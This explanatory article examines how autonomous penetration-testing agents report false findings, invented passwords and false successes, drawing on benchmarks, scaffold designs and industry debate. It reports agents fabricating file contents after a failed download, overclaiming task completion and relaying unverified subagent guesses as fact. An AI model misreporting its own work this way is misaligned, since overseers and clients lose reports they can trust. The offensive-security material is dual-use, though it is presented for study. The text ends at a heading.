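# Invented vulnerabilities, fabricated credentials and false success claims by autonomous hacking agents

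## What hacking agents report and how a report can be false

An autonomous hacking agent is a language model that plans and runs the steps of a cyberattack or security test through software tools, without a person choosing each step. Security firms use such agents for penetration testing, which is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. Criminals and state groups use similar software without permission. In both cases the agent reports its findings and results as it works, such as a flaw in a server, a password for an account, or a machine it now controls. Some of these reports are false, and the agent or its operator may act on them before anyone notices.

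Hacking agents follow an order of work that human testers settled long ago. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists the phases as reconnaissance (learning which machines and programs a network contains), scanning for flaws, exploitation (using a flaw to do what the owner forbids), privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine), lateral movement from one machine to the next, and reporting. Early language-model systems such as PentestGPT, from 2023, only gave advice. The model proposed a command, and a person typed it in and pasted the output back. Developers soon connected models directly to scanners and command lines, so that person was no longer needed. This also removed an unplanned check on false reports, since someone who types in a password and watches the login fail is unlikely to record a success.

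### The model, the tools and the scaffold

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the scaffold, turns that text into action. Dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, calls this layer the harness and says it gives the model access to tools, keeps it within the agreed targets, stores its memory and parses its output. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, diagram the loop between the model and this software. The model writes an action, a tool or terminal executes it, and the output returns as text, which the model uses to write the next action. During the test, the model can base its description of the target only on that returned text.

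Much of what people call "the agent" therefore lies outside the model. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scaffold named ARTEMIS and compares it with ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model divides the work among sub-agents and writes instructions for each. A task list and notes record the state of the test. A long test produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold works in sessions. After each one, it summarises progress, clears the model's context and resumes from the summary. A triage module tries to reproduce each finding (an agent's report that a particular weakness exists) before the scaffold submits it.

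GPT-5 submitted eleven findings when run inside ARTEMIS, seven inside OpenAI's Codex and five inside a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. Part of the gap arose because Codex ended its own run in under twenty minutes, while Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ATOBench* that the same agent chooses the probes and decides what the responses prove. It uses the target's replies both to choose its next action and to support its final claim, so misreading a single reply can lead to errors in both.

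### An invented engagement

Suppose a town library hires a firm to test its network, and the firm assigns the job to an agent. The network has three machines: a public website, a catalogue server and a server that holds the loan records. On the loan server, the librarian has saved a file containing a random string, which testers call a flag. Recovering the flag is meant to prove that the attack succeeded. Most of the benchmarks that He and colleagues reviewed give a score of 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else.

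| Step | What the agent reports | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the network | The catalogue server runs version 4.1 of its program | The installed program is version 4.1, whatever its welcome page displays |
| Suspect a flaw | Version 4.1 has a published flaw that lets visitors read private files | The flaw affects 4.1, and the library has not already repaired it |
| Test the flaw | The flaw works on this server | A visitor's request brings back a private file that ordinary browsing would not |
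| Obtain a credential | A file contains the password for the account "backup", and the password works | The file contains exactly that string, and the records server accepts it today |
| Enter | The agent has logged in to the records server | The server has opened a session for "backup", and commands sent through it run there |
| Report | An outsider can read every reader's loan history | The earlier steps hold, and "backup" has the right to open the loan records |

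The right-hand column lists facts about the library's machines, and these facts don't depend on how confident or detailed the agent's wording is. The rows also depend on each other. If the catalogue server really runs version 4.3, which no longer has the flaw, the claim in the second row is false, and anything the agent later writes about private files needs another explanation.

A report can also be true by luck. If an agent reports a guessed password without trying it and the guess happens to be right, the report is true, but nobody should have relied on it. Chen and colleagues account for this by crediting a run with "grounded verification" only if the evidence turned up during the run, the final report states the flaw, and the record of the run supports that statement. They use separate labels for flaws the agent declares without support and for evidence it finds but leaves out of the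 report.

### Four kinds of false claim

A false finding is a reported weakness that does not exist or that nobody can exploit as described. At the library, the agent might send its test request, receive the catalogue's ordinary error page and report that the flaw works. Jay Kaplan, chief executive of Synack, lists this pattern in *Agentic AI Pen Testing* (2026) among those his company filters out. Synack sells testing by human researchers, so it has a commercial interest in the failings of agents. He also lists a published flaw attributed to the wrong version of a program, and a test that reads convincingly but changes nothing on the target. Dos Santos describes a subtler case, in which an agent reports SQL injection, which means slipping commands to a database through a web form, because the text it sent came back in the page. The site had made that text harmless before displaying it.

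A fabricated credential is a password, key or token that the agent invented, misremembered or wrongly reported as working. If an agent reports a password that doesn't work for the library's "backup" account, it may have invented the password. It may also have read a real password and got one character wrong when reproducing it after the scaffold condensed its notes. Or it may have copied the password correctly but reported a working login without trying it, unaware that the library replaced the password last spring. All three errors look the same in the agent's report. Searching the recorded tool output would reveal the invented and miscopied passwords, but only a login attempt would reveal the outdated one.

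A false success claim is a statement that the agent compromised a system or reached a goal when it did not. Lin and colleagues documented one on the university network. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server's replies were marked "200 OK", the code a web server sends with a page it has delivered normally. The server had in fact refused the login and redirected ARTEMIS to the login page, and the code referred to the delivery of that page. A person using a browser would have seen the empty login form again. This also counts as a fabricated credential, because the agent reported that a password worked when it did not.

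Agents also make false claims about flags, which are meant to make success hard to fake. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen open-source scaffolds on a common set of challenges. In one challenge, three of them decoded a string on the home page that read "I'm a Script Kiddie", took it for the flag and ended the task. In another, an agent had already assembled the right attack when it mistook its own test text, which the page had displayed back to it, for the flag. Some false successes involve no mistake by the model. One scaffold searched the model's output for anything in the format of a flag. When the model wrote a placeholder in that format, the scaffold stopped the run as a success, although the model had not treated the placeholder as the answer. The definition therefore has to apply to the model and scaffold together.

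False success also occurs outside hacking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines it, for agents in general, as a mismatch between an agent's claim that it completed a task and the actual state of the environment. Developers now audit their own models for it. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (documents that describe a model's tested behaviour) for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

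The overstated finding is the mildest of the four and probably the hardest to argue with, because it is based on something true. The library agent reports a critical leak of staff names and e-mail addresses, which the library publishes on its contact page. Dos Santos traces one common form to grading a flaw by its name, so that any SQL injection is labelled critical regardless of what the test demonstrated. His system sorts claims into supported findings, observations that are true but harmless, claims with insufficient evidence and invalid claims. An overstated finding is often a harmless observation filed as a supported finding. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation against about thirty organisations in which the agent both overstated findings and reported credentials that did not work.

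### Scanner alarms, missed flaws and lies

Security staff dealt with false reports long before language models. A conventional vulnerability scanner compares a system's responses with the signatures of known flaws and lists the matches. A wrong match is a false positive, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *False Positive* as "an alert that incorrectly indicates that a vulnerability is present". According to NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, scanners can produce many false positives and can also overstate a risk. In the guide's example, a scanner marks a file server as a moderate risk because the server sends passwords unencrypted, although its owner uses it only for public downloads that need no password.

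Two of the four kinds of false report resemble errors made by older, signature-based tools. A signature is a fixed rule, so an expert who knows the rule can see why it misfired. An agent instead writes a new explanation for each claim, which may read just as well when the flaw is imaginary, and then acts on the claim. Signature matching also produces nothing like an invented password. The call for human review, in which a person checks a claim before anyone relies on it, is older than these agents. In 2008, NIST advised having someone with expertise in networks and operating systems interpret such tools' results.

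The opposite error is when an agent fails to report a flaw that exists. In the university test, four-fifths of the professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS examined the same page, but submitted only some lesser misconfigurations before moving on. These findings were not false, but a client who assumed the list was complete would have been badly misled.

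Deliberate deception requires more than a false statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false and intends the listener to accept it. None of the four kinds of false report depends on either condition. Calling the library agent's false login a lie would require knowing what the model believed about the login. This is hard to establish, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), because a change of context easily shifts what a model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. The overclaiming study put no pressure on its agents and never told them to lie or conceal anything. A false report is therefore poor evidence of intent to deceive, though it does not rule it out. A report can also be false because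 the target misled the agent. Chen and colleagues altered certain replies so that real flaws looked absent, and an agent that reads such a reply correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Precision and what it leaves out

The usual measure of how far to trust an agent's findings is precision, the share of them that turn out to be true:

precision = true findings reported ÷ all findings reported

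If the library agent reports five flaws and a technician confirms four, its precision is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Missed flaws don't affect precision, but they lower recall, which is the share of existing flaws that the agent found. If the network contains ten flaws, the agent's recall is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Recall is much harder to know on a live network because nobody has the full list of flaws.

In the university test, one professional had higher precision than the better ARTEMIS configuration but found fewer real flaws. The professional submitted three findings, all valid, for a precision of 100%, while ARTEMIS submitted eleven, nine of them valid, for a precision of 82%. According to Dos Santos, designers face a trade-off because a scaffold that accepts every plausible claim produces reports that clients cannot trust, while one that requires strict proof discards real flaws whose evidence is ambiguous.

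Precision also weights all false findings equally, so a wrong claim about a web server's settings lowers it as much as an invented route into the loan records. Precision covers only findings, so it does not fall when an agent uses a made-up password during a test but never lists it as a finding.

Those claims in the middle cause the most trouble for an agent working alone. The firm can check the library's final report before the client reads it, but the agent needs the password from the fourth step to carry out the fifth. Either the agent trusts its own claim and carries on, or a validator (a separate program that checks whether a claim is true), a second model or a person tests the claim first. If a person has to test it, the agent can go no faster than that person can check. This raises the questions of who or what must check an agent's claims before the next step, and whether this limits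 how far the agent can act alone.

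## Three views on whether false claims limit autonomy

People who build, sell and study hacking agents agree that the agents make false claims, but disagree about whether this limits how much an agent can do alone. Some think a person must check the claims, so people will stay involved in attacks and security tests. Others think a program can check them, which would make false claims an ordinary engineering problem. Still others think most of the errors do so little harm that an agent can carry on despite them.

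### People must check the claims

The case for human checking starts from Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude models. Anthropic wrote that Claude's false claims made it necessary to validate every result carefully, and called the problem "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Under that wording, either a person or a program could do the validating.

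Jay Kaplan of Synack is sure that autonomous hacking agents still need people. In *Nobody's in the Cockpit*, he argues that hallucination (when a model makes statements with no basis in fact) forced the attackers to keep human operators at the critical decision points. If a state-sponsored group could not do without people, he reasons, no firm that sells automated testing has managed it either. He compares the arrangement he wants to an airliner, where the autopilot flies most of the route and the pilots are there for the rare event that no checklist covers, so a person would not have to watch every step.

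Kaplan's conclusion suits Synack's business, and Anthropic's report only partly supports it. The report confirms that people approved the main escalations, but it does not give false claims as the reason. A spy service might want an officer to approve each use of a stolen password even if its hacking agent were never wrong, because each use risks exposing the operation.

Kaplan's other main example is cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. The project stopped paying outsiders to report flaws after 95% of the reports it received were invalid. By Kaplan's figures, only about a fifth of the reports were plainly AI-generated, so AI's share of the problem is uncertain. The example shows how much work unchecked claims create for whoever receives them, but it provides little evidence about an agent whose developer checks its claims before sending them.

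In *Why Agentic Pentesting Can't Fix the False Positive Problem*, the security firm Blueinfy gives a different reason for keeping people involved. It points out that agents run the same scanners that produced false alarms before, and may just produce those alarms faster. It adds that some findings depend on facts about the business that no tool can observe. Suppose the library's agent downloads a table of 4,000 names from the loan server. The names may belong to real readers, or the developers may have made them up to test the software. The server's reply looks the same either way, so someone at the library has to say which they are. Blueinfy concludes that people still have to check findings, but they check a list the agent has selected instead of raw scanner output.

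### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The argument for human checking gets much of its force from a simple calculation. If an agent reports each step correctly with probability *p*, and an attack needs *N* steps in a row, then:

probability that all *N* reports are correct = *p*^*N*

If each of an agent's reports has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all the reports in a ten-step attack are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The agent would therefore make at least one false report in about 40% of such attacks. Since each step builds on the ones before it, one false report may be enough to ruin the attack.

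| Accuracy per step | All 10 reports correct | All 20 reports correct | Longest chain with better than even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 692 steps |

The last column also shows that a small improvement, from 95% to 99%, makes the longest chain about five times longer. The calculation therefore gives a reason not to rely on a weak agent, but much less reason not to rely on a strong one.

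It also assumes that errors are independent, so that a false report at one step doesn't change the chance of one at another. Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads one server's login page will probably misread the next server of the same make, and may get everything else right. If an agent makes no errors on half of the networks it attacks and is right 90% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is still 95%, but it gets through ten steps without an error 67% of the time rather than 60%.

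In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. They gave 19 models jobs of up to twenty connected parts, and also gave them each part as a separate task. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate tasks. If the parts succeeded or failed independently, it would complete about 35% of the twenty-part jobs, but it completed 72.7%. That figure comes from only 55 runs, but even the lower end of its 90% confidence interval, 45.5%, is above the prediction. Across all the models, the predicted success rate was 41% and the actual rate was 74%, excluding two groups of tasks in which no model finished the longest job.

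Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues graded a long job only on its last part and the earlier parts it depended on, so errors in other parts did not affect the grade. They think the rest arises because a model that copes with the start of a job usually copes with the end. The result may not carry over to hacking, because every task in the benchmark began with a truthful error message explaining what had gone wrong. A system under attack often gives no explanation, and its owner may have set it up to mislead intruders.

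Errors can also depend on each other, making long runs worse than the formula predicts. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, this happens because most agents are poor at detecting and undoing early errors. But the formula already assumes that agents never recover from an error, so the error rate would also have to rise during the run. That could easily happen if, for example, an agent writes a false password into its notes and then misinterprets every refused login because of it.

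Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found something similar in 95 failed runs by teams of agents on research and software tasks. The error that caused the failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice their errors and recover. But the results suggest that a contradiction in the tool output is not enough to make an agent correct itself.

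Writers sometimes use the formula to explain poor results without measuring the error rate at each step. *Less Is More* (2026) does this for an agent that correctly answered 25% of questions about program code, compared with 58% for a method that left less to the model. The paper notes that 90% accuracy per step over an average of 4.8 steps would give roughly 59%, but acknowledges that its experiment did not isolate compounding as the cause. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. The 60% is therefore best treated as a rough baseline, and whether an agent notices its own errors probably matters at least as much as how many it makes.

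### A program can check the claims

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt is a researcher at XBOW, a company that sells autonomous penetration tests. He presented the engineering view in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* at the 2025 Black Hat security conference. He begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If 10,000 people take the test, it will probably identify the one who is ill but also wrongly flag about 100 others. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

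Most places where an agent looks for a flaw don't have one, so even a model with good judgement will produce mostly false findings if simply asked whether each suspected flaw is real. Making the model somewhat more accurate would not help much. Dolan-Gavitt's solution is to make the agent supply evidence for each claim and have ordinary code with no AI in it check that evidence, rather than rely on the model's judgement. For example, the code might check whether the agent has recovered a planted flag.

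Under this rule a wrong guess wastes only some computing time. According to XBOW's abstract for the talk, this lets the agent make "arbitrarily many attempts" without creating more work for human reviewers. XBOW's agent attacked thousands of web applications, making a hundred attempts on each for every kind of flaw it was looking for. By the time of the talk the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the people who maintained the software and sending them the reports.

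In *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, XBOW agrees with Kaplan that neither a smarter model nor a better prompt will fix the problem, because a model works out what is plausible and cannot observe what happened. But XBOW, unlike Kaplan, treats this as a reason to build a better checking system. Human testers also start with a suspicion and then try to prove it. XBOW wants the model to supply the suspicions and other software to supply the proof.

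Checking also makes long runs more reliable. If a validator caught four out of every five false reports and the agent repeated the step each time, an agent with 95% accuracy would pass on a false report only about 1% of the time. Its chance of getting through ten steps without an error would rise from 60% to about 90%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same idea to long tasks in general, and proposes dividing the work into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as they occur, before they build up.

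This only works if the checking happens between steps. A validator that examines the final report will keep a false finding from reaching the client, but it won't stop the agent from spending hours on a password that never existed. XBOW (2026) suggests that buyers of such tools ask whether the product checks intermediate claims or only the final result.

Dolan-Gavitt's argument about rare events also applies to validators. If an agent makes 100,000 failed attempts and the validator wrongly accepts one in a thousand, the client will receive 100 false findings. Unlimited guessing is therefore safe only with a validator that is almost never wrong. Checking for a long random string meets that standard because an agent has practically no chance of guessing it. Other checks are looser, and Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which an agent satisfied a validator without finding a real flaw. He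 also acknowledged that some flaws are hard to check automatically, especially those that depend on what a user should be allowed to do.

XBOW has as much reason to play down the need for people as Synack has to stress it, but its position is fairly moderate. *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, XBOW's notes to a later interview, calls validation the hardest problem in AI penetration testing and concludes that autonomous systems work best with structured tools and human oversight. The notes also raise the possibility that language models will eventually replace some of the validators. So XBOW claims that software can take over most of the checking, but not that nobody will be needed.

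### Many errors do little harm

In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) argue that hallucination matters less in penetration testing than in other software work. Human testers already deal with misleading tool output, an incomplete picture of the network and wrong assumptions about it, and they cope by forming hypotheses and testing them. Happe and Cito think a model that occasionally invents a fact is doing something similar, and that small amounts of hallucination can even be useful.

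A tester at the library might notice that the "catalogue" account has the password "catalogue2019" and try "backup2019" on the backup account. That password is also invented, and nobody would object to it. If an agent invents the same password and reports that it found it in a file, the server will reject it in the same way, so the false claim wastes one login attempt.

Happe and Cito present their explanation as speculation, based partly on the thirteen years one of them has spent as a professional tester. They did not measure how much harm hallucinations do. The comparison also leaves out that the tester treats "backup2019" as a guess and drops it when it fails, while the agent's notes may record it as a fact. The agent corrects such an error only if it interprets the failure properly, which ARTEMIS did not do when the university server refused its login. False success claims are even harder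 to correct because they often end the run before a later step can expose the mistake, as happened to three scaffolds with the "Script Kiddie" string.

The case for tolerating errors is stronger for criminals. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, consider an attacker who wants money from any victim. For this attacker, they write, "failures, hallucinations, or partial exploit success do not meaningfully constrain adversarial effectiveness". The attacker can try thousands of targets cheaply and needs only a few successes to make a profit. Although extra steps lower an agent's chance of completing an attack in which every step must succeed, extra targets raise the chance that at least one attack works. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

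Happe and Cito describe a case of this from legitimate research. Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model a hundred times on part of the Linux operating system's code, and eight runs correctly identified a security flaw in it. An 8% success rate would be plenty for an attacker, although someone would still have to pick out the eight correct answers. The failures had no consequences because Heelan was examining a copy of the code, with no defender watching.

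On somebody else's network, failed attempts take time and may raise alarms, as Happe and Cito acknowledge. The same agent often finds different flaws each time it runs against the same system. Running it repeatedly is the obvious remedy, but that costs more and could expose a covert test. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that attackers can tolerate failure better than defenders because one successful campaign may be all they need, but that each campaign has to get past several defences, and a mistake at any of them could end it. Systems lock accounts after too many wrong passwords, and failed attempts can reveal the attacker's aims and equipment, which makes the next campaign harder. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may also have to succeed many times, because defenders keep finding and removing the intrusion.

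The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how often failures raise alarms. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example has only one target, each attempt still has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker has about a 29% chance of getting in before the alarm. If only 1% of failures raise an alarm, the chance is about 67%.

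Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge the objection that attacks often require stealth and discipline, which might put attackers off unreliable agents. They reply that phishing kits and other automated tools were also unreliable at first but still made money. This is a good answer for a criminal who can move on to another company, but a much weaker one for a spy service that wants the files of one particular ministry. A firm doing an authorised test has other concerns, since its agent could lock the client's staff out of their accounts, and the client has to investigate every false finding in the report.

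### What would settle the disagreement

Much of this disagreement is about facts, starting with what causes the false claims. If they result from the way language models produce text, as Kaplan and XBOW both believe, someone or something will always have to check the agents' claims. If many come from faults in the scaffold, such as notes that lose a detail or a rule that accepts anything formatted like a flag, developers can fix those faults one by one.

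The rate of false claims in current models also matters. By the formula above, an agent with 95% accuracy needs help within about a dozen steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy could work through hundreds. Kaplan cites tests in which every leading model of 2026 had a hallucination rate above 10%. Those tests measured general factual accuracy, and an agent that can look at the server's reply before reporting may do better or worse.

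Dolan-Gavitt's approach depends on how many kinds of claim software can check, and on when the others come up in an attack. A program can test whether a password works, but it probably can't tell whether a table of names describes real people. The agent can still carry out the whole attack alone if most of the claims that need human judgement come at the end, in the report. If they come in the middle, it has to stop and wait for a person to check them.

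How much that waiting matters depends on how much time human review takes. Someone who needs ten minutes to check a claim can check 48 in an eight-hour day, which is more than enough for an agent that produces five important claims a day but far too few for a fleet that produces thousands. An agent could need human approval and still do nearly all of the work. Anthropic would then be right that false claims are an obstacle to full autonomy, but the obstacle would do little to protect potential victims.

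If Zhuo and colleagues are right, we should expect real criminals who attack many targets to be willing to let agents run unattended and accept the failures. Kaplan's view implies that even capable groups still keep people involved in important decisions because they cannot trust what their agents report.

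## How false claims arise during an attack

To find out why an agent made a false claim, someone has to read its log, the record of every command it ran and every reply it received. Peng and colleagues ran their thirteen open-source scaffolds and two baselines, which were general coding agents with a short prompt and a few tools, on 22 web-hacking challenges published by XBOW. All fifteen used DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried every challenge twice, producing 660 logs. Further runs with other models, or with parts of a scaffold removed, brought the total to more than 1,500. Over 15 researchers with a security background spent four months reviewing the logs.

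Eight of the thirteen scaffolds reported an invented flag on at least one challenge. The false claims in their logs and in those from smaller studies have several causes, some in the model and others in the scaffold.

### Misread replies

Sometimes the target returns accurate information and the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it, as ARTEMIS did when it took the code "200 OK" to mean that a login had succeeded. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar case from ordinary web browsing. An agent tasked with logging in to a site did so, but then clicked the "Logout" link, which ended its session and made the "Login" link reappear. The agent reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." A login link normally appears only for visitors who have not logged in, so its presence was evidence against the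 agent's claim. The software recorded no error because every click had worked.

An agent can also be wrong about which computer it is looking at. In *AutoPentest*, Henke (2025) ran an agent based on GPT-4o against three practice machines. Its sub-agents sometimes assumed that their command line already gave them access to the target, although no earlier step had broken in. They then ran commands to identify the operating system and sometimes to look for a flag. The output of such commands is real, but it describes the tester's own computer.

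An early error can cause a good plan to fail. LuaN1ao, one of the scaffolds in Peng and colleagues' comparison, correctly identified that a challenge required combining two flaws, but the attack failed because it had earlier misidentified a Python program as PHP.

For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) read 200 logs of failed attempts by five scaffolds and attributed 16% of the failures to misread tool output or missing knowledge. An agent can fail without claiming anything false, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents make false claims.

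Defenders let intruders into decoy systems, called honeypots, to watch or delay them. A successful connection doesn't prove that a machine is real, so the agent in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) runs a detector before accepting that it is.

### Plausible names

When a language model lacks a fact, it tends to produce something that fits the context. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents 200 simple reading, writing and searching tasks and interfered with their tools. In one example, the download tool did not work, so the agent made up the missing file's contents, saved them and reported success. A fabricated file is worse than a false sentence in a report because a later step that opens the file will seem to confirm the download.

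Hacking tools often need exact names. Metasploit, one of the most common, is a library of ready-made attack programs called modules, and an agent must give a module's exact path to run it. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) treat invented technical names as one of two main causes of failure, along with poor memory. In one example, their model needed a module that lists the user names on a server, but it wrote a path that had the wrong category and ended in a name that Metasploit does not use.

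Li and colleagues built a scaffold that compares the last part of each path with the names of 3,253 real modules and substitutes the closest match:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other ÷ length of the longer name)

For example, changing "catalog_scan" to "catalogue_scan" takes two edits, and the longer name has 14 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. The scaffold also keeps a list of the commands it has tried and whether each one worked. Li and colleagues tested the scaffold with GPT-4o on seven flawed services on a practice machine, running it ten times on each, and then switched off each part of the scaffold in turn.

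| Correction module | List of past commands | Successful runs out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 59 (84%) |
| Off | On | 50 (71%) |
| On | Off | 46 (66%) |
| Off | Off | 38 (54%) |

The correction module probably helps, since it gained nine runs with the list and eight without it. But besides correcting names, it fills in required settings that the model left out and checks that the attack code suits the target. Switching the module off removed all of these functions together, so this design does not isolate how much of the gain came from correcting names.

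Li and colleagues report that 16 of 53 module calls used invented names and that the scaffold recovered 10 of them. The 53 calls cannot cover all the runs, because the full version alone succeeded 59 times and each success would have needed a module. Li and colleagues explain three of the full version's eleven failures, and none of the three involved an invented name. In two, the attack had worked, but the agent failed to connect to the session it had opened.

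An invented module name is also unlikely to lead to a false claim by itself, because Metasploit cannot load a module that does not exist. The agent wastes an attempt and receives an error message. Replacing the invented name with the wrong real module may be riskier, because that module may run normally and the agent could then report a result for a test it never performed. On a separate set of 78 invented names, the correction method found a working module with the intended purpose only about 52% of the time.

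Error messages do not always help. Huang and colleagues found that several older models kept issuing malformed commands even when corrective feedback was available.

The scaffold can also supply the plausible material. Peng and colleagues found that the agent in a scaffold named Cruiser relied too heavily on a built-in collection of example passwords and got stuck at login pages. Without the collection, the agent found the right username and password through its own tests. When they removed Cruiser's whole knowledge base, its total score rose from 42 to 57.

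### Details lost in summaries

Scaffolds condense or discard older text partly because models perform worse as their context (the text a model can take in at once) fills up. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

In 18% of the failed attempts that Deng and colleagues read, the agent lost information it had found earlier. Typically, it found credentials during reconnaissance but no longer had them when it needed them, so it had to search again or failed to log in.

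Some scaffolds discard a lot of information. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, H-Pentest condensed its history once it passed 6,400 tokens (words or parts of words), and CHYing kept only the last ten messages. After a website rejected Tinyctfer's input and specified what it would not accept, Tinyctfer recorded only that the attempt was "BLOCKED". That note did not show what to change in a later step.

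Li and colleagues compared ways of storing an agent's history, running the agent five times with each. With periodic summaries, the agent succeeded once, and 69% of its commands were repeats. With a plain list of commands and outcomes, it succeeded all five times, and 17% of its commands were repeats. Five runs per method is a very small sample, but the gap is large.

The plain list can also cause errors, because it records the model's judgment of whether each command worked but omits the reply behind that judgment. If the model records a refused login as a success, later steps have only the wrong label to go on.

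### Guesses that become facts

Many scaffolds divide the work among several agents, and one agent can treat another's guess as fact. CHYing's planner usually offered two plans and rated its confidence in each. Peng and colleagues found that the main agent often adopted the higher-rated plan, so the scaffold explored only one path and the planner's uncertainty had no effect.

Notes can have the same effect within a single agent. Tinyctfer's agent often wrote notes but read them back in only two of the logs. In one of those, because of a note, the agent returned to a type of attack that did not work and wasted a lot of compute on repeated attempts.

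Newer models can also pass on unchecked claims. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". For example, a subagent might make a reasonable guess and write "the password is probably reused on the records server". If the main agent drops the word "probably" from its report, it falsely presents the guess as a confirmed finding, though neither agent exactly invented it.

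A scaffold can pass on guesses without treating them as facts. CTFSOLVER, the scaffold with the highest score, has one agent suggest possible flaws and then sends other agents to test them in parallel. Deng and colleagues' own scaffold keeps credentials in a database outside the conversation and scores each piece of evidence by type, giving a working login 1.0, a plausible hypothesis 0.5 and a speculative one 0.3. If the scaffold assigns these scores correctly, they keep a guess from being mistaken for a fact.

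### Text that looks like a flag

Most of the invented flags in Peng and colleagues' study came from agents that accepted text because it looked like a flag. The clearest example is challenge 028, the source of the "Script Kiddie" string. To solve it, an agent had to combine a flaw that exposes files with another that allows uploads. The home page contained the string in base64, a common way to write data as plain text, which anyone can decode. The decoded string had underscores for spaces and curly braces around it.

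Flags in these challenges consist of the word "flag" followed by text in curly braces. The decoded string had the braces but not the word. Several agents accepted it as the flag anyway and never completed the attack.

The agents had two reasons to doubt the string. Its format was incomplete and, more importantly, it came from a page that any visitor could open, so it could not show that an agent had broken in. The agents judged the string by its appearance and ignored where they had found it.

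Peng and colleagues' text names three scaffolds that made this mistake, and their table of cases adds a fourth, H-Pentest. The table gives the following totals for all the challenges:

| Scaffold | Challenges with an invented flag, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| CHYing | 9 |
| H-Pentest | 6 |
| Tinyctfer | 5 |
| SickHackShark | 4 |
| CyberStrike | 3 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 1 |

The table has six scaffolds rather than eight. The higher figure probably includes two that invented a flag only after a change of model.

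The scaffolds CHYing and H-Pentest invented the most flags and also have the crudest memory. Lost context may therefore contribute to invented flags, although nobody tested this by giving the two scaffolds better memory. Weak performance alone does not explain the invented flags, because PentestGPT and VulnBot had the lowest scores and do not appear in the table.

On challenge 022, the agent in the SickHackShark scaffold uploaded a test file containing a made-up flag to see whether the server would process it, then mistook its own test text for the real flag. A test string that didn't resemble a flag would have avoided the confusion.

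### Scaffolds that stop too early

The sub-agent-autopt scaffold ended a run because its model had written a placeholder, which was the scaffold's only invented flag. CHYing had a similar fault on another challenge, where its monitoring software intercepted a placeholder and submitted it automatically.

Peng and colleagues think better design can prevent such errors, but doubt that developers can entirely stop models from misjudging strings. They did not count cases in which an agent ended a failed run by saying a value was "probably" the flag, because the system had not recorded a success. A less carefully designed scaffold might have searched that summary too and turned an acknowledged guess into a false success claim.

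### Whether changing the model helps

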